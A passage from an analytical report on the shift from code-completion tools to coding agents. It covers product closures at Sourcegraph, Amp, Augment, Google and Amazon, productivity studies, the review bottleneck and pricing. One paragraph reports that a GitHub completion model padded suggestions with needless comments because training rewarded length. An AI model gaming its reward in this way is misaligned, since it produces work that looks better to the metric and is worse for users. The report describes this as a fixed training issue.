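In three cases, the vendor said that agents had made its suggestions or chat less worthwhile. The first was Cody, a chat and code-completion assistant from Sourcegraph, which sells code search. Sourcegraph closed Cody's Free and Pro plans to new users on June 25, 2025, ended both on July 23, and pointed the plans' users to Amp, its new agent. In *Changes to Cody Free, Pro, and Enterprise Starter plans*, Sourcegraph explained that better models could now take on whole tasks with more autonomy.

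Some customers still wanted the old product. On Sourcegraph's forum, warrenhharding, in *How about keeping both Amp and Cody*, offered to pay "a much higher fee" than the price of Pro and worried that they couldn't afford Amp. Staff replied that the company was committed to Amp. The post shows that a vendor may close a product some people would still pay for, though we can't tell from it how many others felt the same.

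Companies can still buy Cody, but there is little public sign that Sourcegraph is actively developing it. Sourcegraph's *Changelog April 20th updates* (2026) announces AI features other than Cody for current Cody Enterprise plans. According to Real Python's *Sourcegraph Cody*, Sourcegraph now promotes its search products more prominently, and one of them is replacing Cody's browser chat for customers who have both.

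Amp went further and abandoned suggestions altogether. It released a completion feature, Amp Tab, in June 2025, then announced in *Tab, Tab, Dead* that the feature would stop working at the end of January 2026. Amp's reason was that completion tools came from a time when people expected humans to write most code. By the time of the announcement, the agent wrote 90% of the code that Amp's own team shipped, and some users said they had not opened an editor in days. Amp recommended Cursor, Copilot or Zed to anyone who still wanted completions.

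Amp's customers are not typical of developers in general. When Sourcegraph and Amp became separate companies in December 2025, Sourcegraph cited their different audiences as a reason. Amp was for people who wanted to be "a year ahead of everyone else". Amp described itself as profitable at the time, so it dropped completions to narrow its focus, not because it was in financial trouble.

The third vendor, Augment Code, ended completions and next-edit suggestions on March 31, 2026 for everyone except Enterprise customers. Its *Planned March 31 sunset for Next Edit and Completions* (2026) attributes the decision to several months of falling use worldwide as "forward-leaning developers" moved to agents. Enterprise customers would keep both features "for now", and Augment Code's *About Code Completions* still lists completions as supported on their plans.

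Falling use is better evidence than a prediction about the future of programming, but Augment published no figures. Its announcement doesn't show how far use fell, whether it also fell among Enterprise customers, or whether people who stopped using Augment's completions switched to a competitor's or stopped using completions altogether. Augment was also promoting Intent, a new product for directing several agents, and planned to shift its effort to that product.

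These three cases are less independent than they look, because two of the decisions came from much the same leadership within about half a year. Slack ran Sourcegraph when it ended the individual Cody plans, then co-founded Amp, which removed Amp Tab.

### Google and Amazon replaced products that already had agents

Google's Gemini Code Assist began as an assistant inside other companies' code editors. Google's *Feature deprecations* records that agent mode replaced an older set of chat tools in October 2025. In May 2026, Google announced that the editor extensions would stop working for individual users on June 18. In the same notice, it ended individual users' access to Gemini CLI, an agent released the previous summer, unless they paid for model use through an API key. Google directed users of both products to Antigravity, a newer set of products designed around agents.

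Google gave the same explanation for both closures, saying that developers now needed several agents working together and that it could serve them best with one product. The closure of the extensions is weak evidence that suggestions and chat lost to agents, because Gemini CLI, an agent with millions of users, closed on the same day. FOSS Force (2026) also notes that Gemini CLI was open source, while its replacement is proprietary.

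Business customers got more time, though less than Google seemed to offer in May, when it told them that their access was unchanged and that support would continue. Google Cloud now lists October 9, 2026 as the last day to buy a new business subscription. Customers cannot renew annual subscriptions after January 31, 2027, or monthly ones after the end of 2027. A company that renews for a year in January 2027 could presumably use the product until early 2028.

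Amazon's assistant began as CodeWhisperer and became Q Developer, which Amazon is now replacing with a separate product, Kiro. *Amazon CodeWhisperer to Q Developer to Kiro* (Soni, 2026) describes this as a progression from completions towards agents. Amazon closed new sign-ups for Q Developer on May 15, 2026, and will end support for its plugins on April 30, 2027. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* argues that the most useful AI tools now go "far beyond code generation and completion" and presents Kiro as an environment where agents work from written specifications.

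But Q Developer already went beyond completion. Real Python's *Amazon Q Developer* describes its agent, which could plan and carry out changes across several files. The product is ending, but the kind of help it began with is still available in Kiro, which offers both inline suggestions and chat, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support*.

Amazon also made Q Developer worse. It removed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model in late May 2026 and offered the newer Opus 4.7 only in Kiro. If use of Q Developer falls in its last year, the decline will be partly due to Amazon's decisions, so it won't show which tool developers would have chosen if both were equally good.

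### Tabnine's sale

Tabnine, a code-suggestion company, changed its business before Tricentis acquired it. According to CTech's *Tricentis acquires Israeli AI startup Tabnine*, the company began in 2013 as Codota, bought a Canadian start-up called Tabnine in 2019 and took its name. Jacob Jackson, who later created Supermaven, built the original Tabnine tool. The company raised $55 million, and in 2025 it laid off 15 of its 80 employees as it concentrated on large business customers. It also launched an agent platform in November 2025, according to Tabnine's *Announcements*.

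Tricentis, which sells software testing tools, bought Tabnine on July 30, 2026. The price was undisclosed, but CTech reports an estimate of tens of millions of dollars, which is too vague to tell whether investors got their money back. Tricentis wanted Tabnine's "context engine", a continuously updated map of how a company's code, documents and systems fit together, to guide its own testing agents (Tricentis, 2026).

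Existing customers keep their support, and Real Python's *Tabnine* still lists completions alongside chat and agents, on business plans only. Tabnine lost its independence, but its product and original feature, completions, survived. Whether Tricentis will keep improving completions is less clear because its announcement barely mentions them.

In most of these cases, businesses kept access longer than individuals. Cody and Augment's completions remain available only to Enterprise customers, Tabnine sells only to businesses, and Google is letting business subscriptions continue after closing the individual ones. This may be because companies value a more limited tool, but the pattern would look the same if vendors were honouring contracts or protecting their larger accounts. Kite's experience suggests another reason, that individual developers bring in too little money to justify the cost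 of serving them.

### Copilot added agents and kept suggestions

GitHub Copilot is the clearest case of a suggestion product whose owner added autonomous features and kept the original one. It launched in 2021 as an "AI pair programmer", and GitHub introduced an agent mode in February 2025. That spring, GitHub began rolling out agent mode to all Visual Studio Code users and, in the same announcement, released next-edit suggestions for general use (GitHub, 2025). The cloud agent followed in May.

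From then on, GitHub presented Copilot mainly as a platform for agents. Futurum's *GitHub Boldly Maps Out The Agentic Development Universe* describes Agent HQ, announced in October 2025, as a workspace for creating and coordinating several agents. GitHub launched a desktop app in June 2026. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* reports that the app gives each agent session its own isolated copy of the code.

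GitHub kept spending on completions during the same period. In October 2025, its *The road to better completions* still called them Copilot's most widely used feature and introduced a new model for them. Developers accepted 12% more of the model's suggestions and kept 20% more of the suggested characters, and suggestions appeared with 35% less delay. The team had earlier trained models to maximise acceptance rate, but found that this could favour short, easy suggestions, so it began measuring how much accepted text stayed in the file. One early version padded its completions with comments because training had rewarded length, and the team added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

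GitHub's statement about the most used feature predates much of the growth in agent use and may no longer be true. There is clearer evidence that work on suggestions has continued. In February 2026, Duvvur and colleagues wrote that they planned to extend next-edit suggestions from one file to several. In September, GitHub (2026) released suggestions that move the cursor between files in JetBrains editors, along with new controls that let companies limit which files and networks Copilot can reach.

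Copilot also shows how easily merging products can be mistaken for closing one. For years, its users in Visual Studio Code (VS Code) had one extension for suggestions and another for chat. In November 2025, the VS Code team combined the two and, as VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) reports, published the source code for inline suggestions. The original suggestion extension became redundant, but the user experience was supposed to stay the same.

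Few other companies could have followed this route so easily. Copilot had many subscribers, and its owner, Microsoft, also makes the most important editor it runs in. GitHub could add agents to customers' existing subscriptions, while Supermaven and Kite would have had to build a second product with much less money. Keeping both kinds of tool did not protect Copilot's share of developers, which fell in the JetBrains surveys described earlier.

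### Companies still investing in suggestions

In the Cursor forum thread *Is autocomplete (Tab) being developed or planned further?*, a user noted that the company's last big public update on Tab, its suggestion feature, was from September 2025 and asked whether Cursor had abandoned it. A staff member replied that Tab was still one of Cursor's key products and that the company was improving its predictions, speed and training. The staff member added that agents suited larger tasks, Tab suited careful local edits, and "most users use both".

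The staff member's claim that most users use both Tab and agents is hard to reconcile with the company's own ratios of Tab users to agent users. Those ratios mean that at most 40% of users could have used both in March 2025, and at most 50% in early 2026, though most could have used both for a while between those dates. The company seems to tell people who like Tab that it is essential, and people interested in agents that hardly anyone presses the Tab key. The staff member's claim that work on Tab continues is more believable, because many customers chose the editor for Tab and dropping that work would damage the product.

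Kilo's main product is an agent, but in late 2025 it turned on completions by default for new users of its Visual Studio Code extension, building them from the open-source completions of another tool, Continue. A month later, Kilo surveyed 157 people who used the feature. Of the 127 whose answers about acceptance it reported, 118 said they accepted suggestions at least sometimes, and nine said they rarely did. People who had switched completions off would have had little reason to answer, so the survey can't show how popular the default was. Kilo kept completions when it rebuilt the extension in 2026, and it advertised them to people leaving Roo Code, a competing agent.

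Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, released a new suggestion feature to all its customers on July 28, 2026. Snowflake's *AI code suggestions in Workspaces (General availability)* (2026) describes suggestions that appear as users write database queries, which users can accept by pressing Tab. Snowflake did not have to persuade developers to adopt a new coding tool, because its customers were already writing queries in its product.

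Cursor, Kilo and Snowflake all include suggestions in products that people also buy for other reasons. These products are good evidence that suggestions are still worth building, but they don't show that a company could survive by selling suggestions alone.

| Case | Independent company | Product on sale under its own name | Suggestions or chat inside a larger product | Active development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
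| Kite | Closed in 2022 | No | No | No |
| Supermaven | Sold to Cursor in 2024 | No; free completions for existing customers | Yes, in Cursor | Through Cursor's Tab |
| IntelliCode in Visual Studio Code | Microsoft continues | No | Copilot's completions replace it | No |
| Cody | Sourcegraph continues | Enterprise only | Yes, with Sourcegraph's search | Little public sign |
| Amp Tab | Amp continues | Never sold separately | No, removed in January 2026 | No |
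| Augment's completions | Augment continues | Never sold separately | Enterprise only | Little public sign |
| Gemini Code Assist | Google continues | Closed to individuals; no new business subscriptions | Until business subscriptions end | Winding down |
| Amazon Q Developer in editors | Amazon continues | Existing customers until April 2027 | Yes, in Kiro | Critical fixes only |
| Tabnine | Sold to Tricentis in 2026 | Business plans only | Yes, beside agents | Unclear since the sale |
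| GitHub Copilot | Already owned by Microsoft | Yes | Yes, beside agents | Yes |
| Cursor's Tab | Subject to a deal with SpaceX | Never sold separately | Yes, beside agents | Yes, according to staff |
| Kilo's completions | Kilo continues | Never sold separately | Yes, beside an agent | Yes |
| Snowflake's suggestions | Snowflake continues | Never sold separately | Yes, in a data product | Yes |

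### How far to trust the stated reasons

A company that closes a product wants its customers to move to its next one, and it usually explains the closure in a way that encourages them to. Sourcegraph, Augment, Google and Amazon all said developers were moving towards agents while announcing that they would concentrate on selling agents. They may well have been right, but they would have had reason to say so even if the old product was losing money, had too few users to be worth maintaining, or competed with the new one for staff.

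Statements that work against a company's interest deserve more weight. Amp sent customers to three competitors for completions, which it had no reason to do unless it believed some of them still wanted the feature. Augment kept supporting completions for its Enterprise customers, whom it had a commercial reason to keep happy. This suggests that at least some of them would have objected to losing the feature.

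Companies' promises of continued support have been poor predictors of what they did next. Supermaven's new owner closed the plugin a year after promising to maintain it, although it partly kept that promise through the free completions. Google stopped selling business subscriptions to Code Assist less than five months after reassuring those customers. Augment was more candid, promising support only "for now".

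### Agent products closed too

Roo Code, an open-source agent that worked inside Visual Studio Code, had more than three million downloads before its developers shut it down on May 15, 2026. Roo Code (2026) explained the decision much as Amp explained removing completions: "we don't believe IDEs are the future of coding". An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with other programming tools built in.

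The team moved to Roomote, a cloud agent that takes requests through workplace tools such as Slack and returns pull requests. Digital Today quotes chief executive Matt Rubens as saying that once an agent can produce a good pull request from a single prompt, people interact with it in a completely different way. The move also had a commercial side. Amplifying lists Roomote at $899 a month for each parallel agent, while the old extension was open source and let people connect their own model accounts.

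Kilo's *The AI Coding Shakeout Is Here* offers another explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell coding tools that compete with products built on their models, which makes it hard for a smaller company to stand out with a single extension. That pressure would hurt a small agent maker as much as a small completion company. Kilo also has a commercial interest here, because it competes for Roo Code's former users. Its migration guide says Roo Code didn't recommend a replacement, but Roo Code's shutdown notice recommends Cline, one of Kilo's rivals.

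Roo Code was not alone. Other agents and automated tools closed, or are due to close, within about a year and a half:

- **November 2025:** Supermaven ended its agent conversations.
- **June 2026:** Google closed Gemini CLI to most individual users.
- **July 2026:** Google shut the consumer version of Gemini Code Assist for GitHub, an automated code reviewer, as Android Authority's *Google is already killing off this helpful Gemini-powered tool* reports.
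- **April 2027:** Amazon is due to end support for Q Developer's plugins, including their agent.

Company sales were also common. Cursor bought Graphite, whose product helps teams review code (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor acquires code review startup Graphite as AI coding competition heats up*). In April 2026 Cursor, whose users had already moved heavily towards agents, agreed to a deal that gave SpaceX an option to buy it. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) described early 2026 as one of the most active recent periods for funding and acquisitions across generative AI. A sale like Tabnine's would therefore not have been unusual even for a company that made only agents.

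Closures of suggestion tools mean little unless they are compared with closures of agent products. Suppose 20 products of each kind were on sale in mid-2025, and eight suggestion products had closed by late 2026. That would be real evidence that suggestion products were in more trouble if only two agent products had closed, but not if eight had. We can't work out these totals from the products described here, because many of them drew attention by closing.

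Even a full count would be biased against suggestion products, which are older on average and so have had more years in which to fail. The fair measure would be closures per year on the market. Many products also belong in both groups. Q Developer and Gemini Code Assist contained agents when their owners decided to close them, so counting them as failed suggestion tools would assume what the count is meant to test.

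The replacements vendors chose are more informative than the number of closures. Google moved users from an agent in the terminal to a platform for several agents, Roo Code's team moved from the editor to the cloud, and Sourcegraph moved individual customers from chat and completions to an agent. None of these companies replaced an agent with a suggestion tool. This shows that vendors expected to make money from agents, and the pattern is consistent across companies that had little else in common.

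Code suggestions were hard to sell separately even before agents competed with them. Kite could not sell them in 2022, when no agent was competing for its customers, and Microsoft could afford to give them away. The same problem would account for much of what happened to Supermaven and to Tabnine's original business, so their histories do not show that developers had stopped wanting suggestions.

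## Whether agents deliver more than suggestions

Developers appear to produce more with agents than with suggestions, but the advantage is much larger in code written than in software released. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the most direct test involved 20 students, and most larger studies compare AI tools with no AI, or suggestions from 2022 with agents from 2025. These studies matter for any claim that constrained assistants can't compete, because vendors that moved customers from suggestions to agents were betting that agents are worth more to buyers.

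### Trials of AI against no AI

The early trials tested tools that only made suggestions, as Copilot did at the time. In Peng and colleagues (2023), programmers with Copilot wrote a small web server in about 56% less time than those without it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of 21% to 56% for controlled experiments on isolated tasks, which puts this result at the top. It also cites a public-sector study of Copilot that found no significant change.

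*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The companies gave code completions to a random subset of their developers, and those with access completed 26% more tasks. Even with 4,867 developers, the standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. This is still the best evidence that suggestions help, because the experiments assigned access at random and measured ordinary work rather than a short exercise.

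By contrast, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In its randomised trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

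It is hard to say which kind of tool slowed the developers down, because they mostly used Cursor, which offers both suggestions and an agent. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, the agent had limited capabilities at the time, and developers worked with it interactively and accepted less than 44% of the code it generated. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they could not remember whether they had used agents at the start. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the agents now on sale, and it provides no evidence that suggestions would have done better.

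A second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the newcomers, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and the researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. AI probably helps most with the developers and tasks left out of the trial, so the true speed-up is likely to be larger.

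METR's other estimates are higher but rest on weaker methods. In a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median answers were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged themselves in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times across seven staff members, which the paper treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

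Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The inference assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. None of these three estimates includes a group limited to suggestions, so they can't show how much of the gain a constrained assistant would have delivered.

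### A small direct trial

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared a constrained assistant with an agent by having the same people use both. In April and May 2025, 20 students who regularly used Copilot spent 40 minutes with it and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order. Each student did the same type of task with both: fixing a bug, adding a feature, or gathering and analysing data. The students solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

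The time saved is less clear. Students who reached a correct solution spent 25.1 minutes on it with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent, but the second figure counts only the time they spent reading the agent's output and writing instructions. Including the agent's own working time, the total was 27.9 minutes. The agent saved effort but didn't deliver results sooner, and the saving matters only if the developer has other useful work to do while waiting. The comparison also includes only about five students who succeeded with Copilot and 12 who succeeded with the agent, and those five may have been unusually quick.

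Unlike in the larger studies, both tools in this trial used models of the same generation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 powered the agent and was also one of the models students could choose in Copilot. Much of the difference therefore probably came from the agent's ability to run commands and act on the results. The agent set up the software environment for students, but with Copilot they had to do it by hand, which took one of them about eight of the 40 minutes.

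Most students, though, pasted the task into Copilot's chat and made little use of completions, so the trial mainly compared an agent with a chat assistant rather than with code suggestions. Three of the paper's four authors worked for the company that makes OpenHands. Participants did better with the agent but often said they would rather keep using Copilot.

Experienced developers might gain more or less than these students. The developers in the first METR trial, who knew their projects well, lost time with AI that same spring. But users who knew more about the task succeeded more often in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), for which a model classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from their transcripts. Sessions reached verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% when the user had at least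 intermediate knowledge.

### Companies that adopted agents

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied how companies' output changed after Cursor made its agent the default mode. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz's summary of the study on Cursor's own website, reports that companies already using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests, relative to the trend at companies that did not use it. The share of pull requests that developers later reverted and the average number of lines edited in each did not change significantly.

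These companies already had Cursor's suggestions and chat, so the 39% comes closer than most figures to measuring what an agent adds. It may understate the effect on people who used the agent, because it includes those who ignored the new default. It could also be too high, because companies that chose an AI editor early may have been speeding up for other reasons, and comparing them with companies that hadn't chosen one can't fully rule that out.

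A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one software company, whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that rise occurred among all developers at once, including those who did not use the tracked tools. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but people may use AI heavily because they already have a lot to do.

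The study does not separate suggestions from agents. The researchers counted developers as using AI in any month when they accepted at least one line in Cursor or used Claude Code at all. During the study the company moved from Cursor to Claude Code, and its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. So the later growth in output coincided with heavier use of agents, but also with better models and a target that everyone knew about.

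When the number of pull requests doubled, the share that were reverts fell slightly. The number of reverts per developer still rose by an estimated factor of 1.4 because there were so many more changes. Reverts reflect only problems that someone notices and thinks serious enough to justify undoing a change. Code can work and still be hard to change later, a problem that programmers call technical debt. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which projects that adopted Cursor sped up for a while but accumulated more of this debt. However, in a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, developers who took over code written with AI had no more trouble maintaining it. The evidence on quality is mixed for AI tools in general and gives little indication of whether agents are better or worse than suggestions.

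### Three kinds of tool on GitHub

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) study suggestions and agents separately in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined public data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of who used Copilot and how. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately. They compared how the two developers' output changed 21 to 30 weeks after the adoption date.

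| Change after adoption | Suggestions (2022) | Agents supervised in real time (2025) | Cloud agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

A release is a numbered version of a program packaged for people to use, so the last row, which measures releases, is the closest to what a buyer wants. Agents raised releases by about twice as much as suggestions did, but the difference is only ten percentage points, and given the standard errors it could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 20 points. The agents' effect also varied by product. Claude Code's adopters made 29% more releases, while the estimated increase was 1.3% for Copilot's agent in the editor and 0.2% for Codex.

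MIT Sloan reports that the study found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and releases by 30%. The 180% is the sum of the effects of all three kinds of tool on commits, and the 30% is the sum of 10% from suggestions and 20% from supervised agents. If the effects add up, a developer who made 100 releases without AI would make 110 with suggestions and 130 with both suggestions and supervised agents. Adding agents would then increase releases by 18% over suggestions alone. The same calculation for pull requests gives a 59% increase.

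These comparisons involve different people as well as different tools. Developers who adopted suggestions in 2022 had been making about 18 commits a week, while those who adopted agents in 2025 had been making about six. Both kinds of tool helped less active developers more, so this difference could exaggerate the advantage of agents, but it doesn't seem to explain the gap in commits. Among the most active quarter of each group, who averaged more than 20 commits a week, commits rose 21% with suggestions and 62% with supervised agents, about three times as much.

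People also tend to adopt new tools when they are busy. The researchers checked for this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Docker may have made some of them more productive, so 23% is the most that this timing could inflate the estimates. Subtracting the full 23% would remove most of the apparent gain from suggestions, but only about a fifth of the gain from supervised agents.

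The effect of better models is harder to adjust for. The model behind Copilot's suggestions did not change during the 2022 part of the study, but among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* similarly reports that better models increased demand for AI at 500 companies using Cursor. Suggestions have also improved since 2022, as GitHub's work on its completion model shows. The table compares an old suggestion tool with a much newer agent, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from autonomy.

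More releases don't necessarily mean more software that people use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat from 2024 to 2025. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time for more apps.

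### When review becomes the limit

A large gain in drafting can produce only a small gain in finished work, because a team can merge only the changes it has reviewed. Suppose a team using suggestions drafts 20 changes a week, and each takes a colleague an hour to review. If an agent triples the drafts to 60 and each review still takes an hour, the team needs 60 hours of review a week, up from 20, to merge them all.

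| Hours available for review each week | Merged with suggestions | Merged with an agent | Agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 60 | 3 times |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 2 times |
| 30 | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | None |

When the team has fewer than 60 hours for review, review time limits how many changes the agent's users can merge. Each hour below 60 reduces their merged changes by one without affecting the users of suggestions, and the agent's advantage disappears at 20 hours.

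A sensible team would move some time from writing to reviewing. If the same people do both, they might have 80 hours a week in total. If each change takes an hour to review, and drafting it takes three hours with suggestions or one with an agent, the team finishes 20 changes a week with suggestions and 40 with the agent. Drafting three times as fast therefore only doubles the output. Even if drafting took no time, the team would finish 80 changes a week, four times as many as with suggestions.

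Changes that never merge use up review time too. In Cursor's figures for its cloud agents in June 2026, about a third of single-turn conversations opened a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 or more turns. Of those pull requests, 67% merged in the single-turn group and 59% in the longer one. Per 100 conversations, the longer group therefore produced about twice as many merged pull requests (roughly 47, compared with 22) and three times as many unmerged ones (roughly 33, compared with 11).

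These figures do not compare agents with suggestions. They also don't show that longer conversations cause better results, since people may keep talking to an agent only when the task matters or is going well. Because more turns mean more human involvement, the figures don't support letting agents work on their own.

If the team with 80 hours merged 90% of the changes it writes with suggestions but only 60% of those from the agent, it would merge 18 changes a week with suggestions and 24 with the agent. The agent's advantage would shrink from 100% to about 33%. This case is pessimistic about the agent, because at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests merged about as often as the others.

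In practice the limit is less abrupt, because more drafts can partly make up for less human effort per draft. Demirer and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from how much the gains from suggestions shrink between lines of code and releases. In their model, if a stage of the work receives A times as much input with the same human effort, its output rises by a factor of (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). If drafting triples, the next stage produces 1.53 times as much, and with unlimited drafting it would produce only 1.59 times as much. They call the model highly stylised. Agents also did better than it predicts for a tool that only helps write code, which makes sense because they can do some later work too, such as preparing pull requests.

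The company with the doubling target avoided the limit mostly by having people review less. Between early 2025 and April 2026, its volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its starting level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% by the end. The number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

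Public AI projects show some of the same tendency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. The review rate fell below 30% for people running fleets of agents. Their work was already reviewed less often than others' in early 2024, at about 50%, so agents account for only part of the difference.

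Sources disagree somewhat about whether human work will keep limiting the gains. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI speeds up the middle of a project, but that better models alone won't be enough to automate deciding what to build or delivering it. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code written and software released may narrow as AI takes over later stages. The company's experience gives the second view some support, since it automated much of its review and the share of reverts did not rise. But no one has shown that its automated reviewers caught what people would have caught. For now, the limit depends partly on the buyer, because a company willing to rely on automated review can get more out of agents than one that needs a person to read every change.

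### What a fair trial would need

Of these studies, only Chen and colleagues tested a constrained assistant against an agent in the same months with similar models. Sarkar's study offers the next-best comparison. It measured what changed when companies that already had suggestions got an agent by default, but those companies were not chosen at random. Demirer and colleagues give separate figures for each kind of tool, but the figures come from different years and different models. The experiments by METR and by Cui and colleagues compared AI with no AI.

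A fair trial would randomly assign some teams to use suggestions only and others to use suggestions plus an agent, since buyers can have both. It should assign whole teams because colleagues have to review one person's extra pull requests, and those colleagues might otherwise be in the other group. The two kinds of tool can't run on identical models because suggestions need small, fast ones. Each group should therefore have the best current product of its kind. To separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of the model, a third group could use the agent's model in a chat assistant.

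The trial would have to last for months. In the GitHub data, activity jumped just after adoption and then fell back, and at the company with the doubling target the gain grew as people used AI more. The researchers would need to count everyone's hours, including reviewers', and record the cost of the tools, the features that reached users and the faults that appeared later. Fixing the tasks in advance would stop developers from holding back tasks they want an agent for, but it would leave out work that people attempt only because they have an agent. Assigning each team a tool for all its work would avoid both problems. Recruitment might also be easier than it was for METR, because nobody would have to work without AI.

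Such a trial would have to be large if the real difference is small. If its data were as noisy as in the experiments by Cui and colleagues, it would need about 4,500 developers, roughly as many as those experiments had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points. The GitHub study suggests a ten-point difference in releases, and detecting that would take about 40,000 developers.

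## Whether buyers pay more for control

Published prices don't show that buyers pay extra for control over coding assistants. GitHub's cheapest business plan for Copilot costs $9 a month more than its cheapest paid individual plan. The business plan has more controls, but it also includes $4 to $9 of extra model use and other benefits, such as a wider choice of models. Buyers may still value control highly, because competition can push the price of a feature far below what people would pay for it.

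### What counts as a control premium

The control premium is the extra amount buyers would pay for more controllability if capability and cost were the same. For example, a company might be willing to pay up to $20 a month per developer for an agent, and up to $26 for an otherwise identical version that logs every command and lets the company close off certain folders. Its control premium would be $6 a month per developer.

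The vendor may not collect that $6. If the log and the folder limits cost 50 cents a month to provide, rivals can undercut one another until the extra charge is close to 50 cents. A small price difference is therefore weak evidence that buyers care little about control. The premium may be negative for some controls. Approval prompts take up developers' time, and some developers would pay to see fewer of them.

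A higher list price is not a control premium if the more expensive plan also includes other things, such as a larger usage allowance. It can also reflect the cost of supply. Running a model on servers reserved for one company costs more than running it on shared ones, and the vendor has to recover that cost. If the company pays, we know the arrangement is worth at least the price to it, but not how much more.

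Spending per user is an even worse measure of any premium for control, because it depends on how much people use the tool. On a metered plan, someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day spends more than someone who gives it one, even though neither has paid for more control.

Spending can also rise without the buyer choosing anything. Copilot reviews pull requests at several levels of effort, and GitHub (2026) announced that the default would change from "Lite" to "Balanced" on September 28. An average review costs $0.25 at Lite and $1.50 at Balanced, according to GitHub's *How model pricing works*. If a company with 1,000 reviews a month ignored the announcement, its monthly bill would rise from about $250 to about $1,500, even with no change in list prices.

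### Copilot's price change in June 2026

Before June 2026, Copilot charged for chat and agents by the request. A quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost the subscriber the same, and GitHub absorbed much of the difference in computing costs. GitHub announced the change that spring, calling the old arrangement "no longer sustainable" because agents were becoming the default way to use Copilot.

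On June 1, GitHub introduced metered pricing. Plan prices stayed the same, and each plan now included a monthly allowance of credits worth one cent each. The table lists the allowances GitHub announced.

| Plan | Price per month | Standard credits per month | Credits from June to August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pro+ | $39 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| Business | $19 per user | 1,900 | 3,000 for existing customers |
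| Enterprise | $39 per user | 3,900 | 7,000 for existing customers |

Chat, agents and code reviews in GitHub Copilot use credits according to the model and the number of tokens. Suggestions use no credits and are unlimited on every paid plan. Businesses can pool their users' credits. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, reports that Pro subscribers in practice get 1,500 credits a month, 50% more than GitHub first announced. GitHub also added a more expensive individual plan, Copilot Max, for heavy users.

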